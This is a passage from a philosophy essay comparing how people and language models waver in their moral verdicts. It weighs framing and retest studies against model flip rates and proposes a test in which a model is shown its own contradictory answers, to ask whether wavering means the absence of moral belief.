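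It is harder to say how many individuals would change their verdicts. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed experiments that gave different wordings or orders to different groups. In one, participants read stories about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When the buyer was a stranger in the first story and a friend in the last, 88 percent thought lying to the friend was worse. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22 percent of people would have judged differently in the other order and 78 percent the same. Across all the significant effects in the review, an average of 80 percent would have judged the same.

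But the difference between two groups gives only the smallest number of people who could have switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. If a share $a$ of one group and a share $b$ of the other agree with a claim, then

$$|a-b| \;\le\; \text{share who would switch} \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b)$$

For the car, between 22 and 46 percent of people might have switched. The average of 80 percent is therefore the most agreement those experiments allow, though including the comparisons that found no significant effect would have raised it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and tested the same people under both framings instead.

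Demaree-Cotton also asks how susceptibility to framing is distributed across people, which matters more for belief than the average does. If a fifth of verdicts depend on the framing, it may sway everyone occasionally, or it may always sway a fifth of people and never the rest. The experiments in the review cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Which figures can stand beside a model's

The kidney experiments come closest to repeated sampling. People had to choose one of two answers, the facts stayed the same, and the researchers counted how often each person gave their usual answer. On disputed pairs, individuals gave it 50 to 100 percent of the time, a range that includes the invented model's 70 percent on the first wording of the nurse question. So a 70 to 30 split does not by itself set the model apart from people.

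Even here, a model's figure depends on its temperature, a setting that people don't have. Most of the other published figures measure different things:

- **Time.** A week separates a person's answers, and in that week they may sleep badly, read the news or think again. Two samples from a model can be seconds apart and start from exactly the same state. The human equivalent would be to rewind someone's life to the moment before they answered, which nobody can do.
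- **Memory.** People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look steadier. Researchers shuffled the details and changed the names to prevent this. A model in a new conversation usually has nothing to remember.
- **Answer format.** On a seven-point scale, someone can move from "neither" to a mild opinion without reversing anything. About 11 percent of the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study moved on to or off the midpoint. With only two answers available, some of those would have been reversals.
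- **Counting.** The noise floor in the Reddit disputes counts a case if any of three runs differed, so it should not be set against the 14 percent of human ratings that crossed a midpoint between two sessions.

Flip rates, which measure how often a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, are the least comparable to human results. Researchers give the same model each wording, while most human experiments give different wordings to different groups of people.

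People waver mainly on close calls, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' reversals were also concentrated in ambiguous disputes. If wavering on close calls is not evidence that a person lacks moral beliefs, it is hard to see why the same pattern should be evidence that a model lacks them.

### Noticing the contradiction

An obvious reply is that people respond to their contradictions. If a friend points out that someone condemned an act in March and excused it in April, she may be embarrassed, explain what she meant, or decide that one of her answers was wrong. Two samples from a model are generated separately, without access to each other, so a contradiction between them can't prompt any such response.

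There is some evidence that people care about being consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people revised a moral verdict after realising that it conflicted with one of their principles, and others in which people judged leaders who abandoned a moral stance to be hypocrites. Schwitzgebel suggests that a wish to be consistent also partly explains the order effects among philosophers, because people who have just said that it is bad to push the man feel some pressure to say that it is bad to flip the switch. If so, each philosopher was trying to be consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when we compare her answers with those she would have given in the other order.

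But the retest experiments do not show people reconciling their answers. The researchers disguised the repeated questions so that nobody would notice them, and most of the reversals came from people who reported no change of mind. In this respect the participants were in much the same position as a model answering in separate conversations. We still credit them with moral beliefs, so actually noticing a contradiction can't be necessary for having them. Similarly, a man with severe amnesia who forgets each conversation within minutes will never notice that he has reversed himself, yet he may have held firm moral convictions since his youth.

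Whether someone who wavers holds a moral belief therefore depends on how they would respond if they saw both verdicts together. A model could have such a disposition too. The experiments on models described so far don't test for it, because they mostly collected each verdict in a new conversation. Experiments on social pressure don't test for it either, because giving way to someone else is different from settling a conflict between one's own answers.

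A researcher could test this with the nurse example by showing the model, in a new conversation, one of its replies that condemns the nurse and one that excuses her. The researcher would explain that the model wrote both in answer to the same question, then ask which it stands by. The following results would help to show whether the model is reconciling the verdicts or merely giving in.

| Change to the test | If the model reconciles its verdicts | If it merely gives way |
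|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two replies | It settles on the same verdict | It favours whichever reply is in a certain position |
| The user hints at a preference, without a reason | It keeps to its verdict | It adopts the user's |
| Ask what was wrong with the rejected reply | It names a mistake, and treats the same mistake alike in similar cases | It finds fault with whichever reply the user questions |
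| Ask for advice to another nurse | The advice fits the verdict | The advice changes with the next hint |

If the model condemned the nurse in 97 of 100 such conversations, whatever the order of the two replies, the original 70 to 30 split would look like a failure to express a view that the model reaches when it sees both replies together. If its answers still split 70 to 30, seeing the contradiction would not have made them more consistent. It might also answer every time that both replies are defensible, which would suggest a steady view that the case is close. The researcher should repeat the test with the replies attributed to a different model. If the results were the same, the model would be judging between two arguments and not, in any special sense, resolving its own inconsistency.

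Even with a good result, a model without memory would differ from a person, who may still remember a week later how they resolved a contradiction, whereas the model would start its next conversation without that resolution. But lasting reconciliation is a demanding standard for belief. The experiments above did not measure how often people meet it, and a philosopher whose verdict changes with the order of the cases may be unaware of the change.

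### The opposite conclusion

Perhaps people who waver on a moral case, like models that do, have no belief about it, and we credit people with one only because we seldom ask them twice. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who favours sharing resources equally between hospitals one day and treating as many patients as possible the next. They say we would not know which policy the doctor really prefers, "if either". Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of the participants whose answers were least stable may not have formed their preferences yet.

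Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong go further and say that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to lack underlying moral values that guide them. Their own results count against applying this to most of their participants. A person who reverses one verdict out of six and holds to the other five shows only that her values don't settle one dilemma, or that they settle it so narrowly that a bad night's sleep can change her verdict.

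The conclusion is more plausible for single cases. Someone who chooses each of two patients about half the time, over twenty repetitions, has no settled belief that the first should get the kidney. She may instead have a settled belief that the two have about equally strong claims, which a forced choice hides. Or she may be in between believing and not believing, as Schwitzgebel says of Geraldine and her son. Neither description fits everyone who answered the same question, because other participants chose the same patient every time. An average of 86 percent can therefore come from a mix of people who have firm views and people who don't.

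Wording may also sway people less when they hold a view strongly. Demaree-Cotton cites research on non-moral questions in which framing effects shrank or vanished when people had strong attitudes, and notes that most moral experiments use bizarre dilemmas that few people feel sure about. But Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may change how strongly people hold an intuition even when their verdict stays the same.

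If we accept the restricted conclusion, the parity argument still defends the claim that a wavering model has some moral beliefs, but it no longer supports the claim that it has one about the nurse. We should judge the model as we would judge a person whose answers about the nurse split 70 to 30 and reversed when someone reworded the question. We would naturally say that many such people haven't made up their minds.

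The argument also applies only to the kinds of inconsistency that people show while keeping their beliefs. In the kidney experiments, the two patients swapped sides of the screen at random, and people still chose the same patient 99 percent of the time on the easy pairs. Llama 2 mostly chose whichever outcome Oh and Demberg had labelled "(B)". If a person answered like that, we would doubt that the answers expressed moral beliefs at all, rather than think the person was wavering over a hard question.
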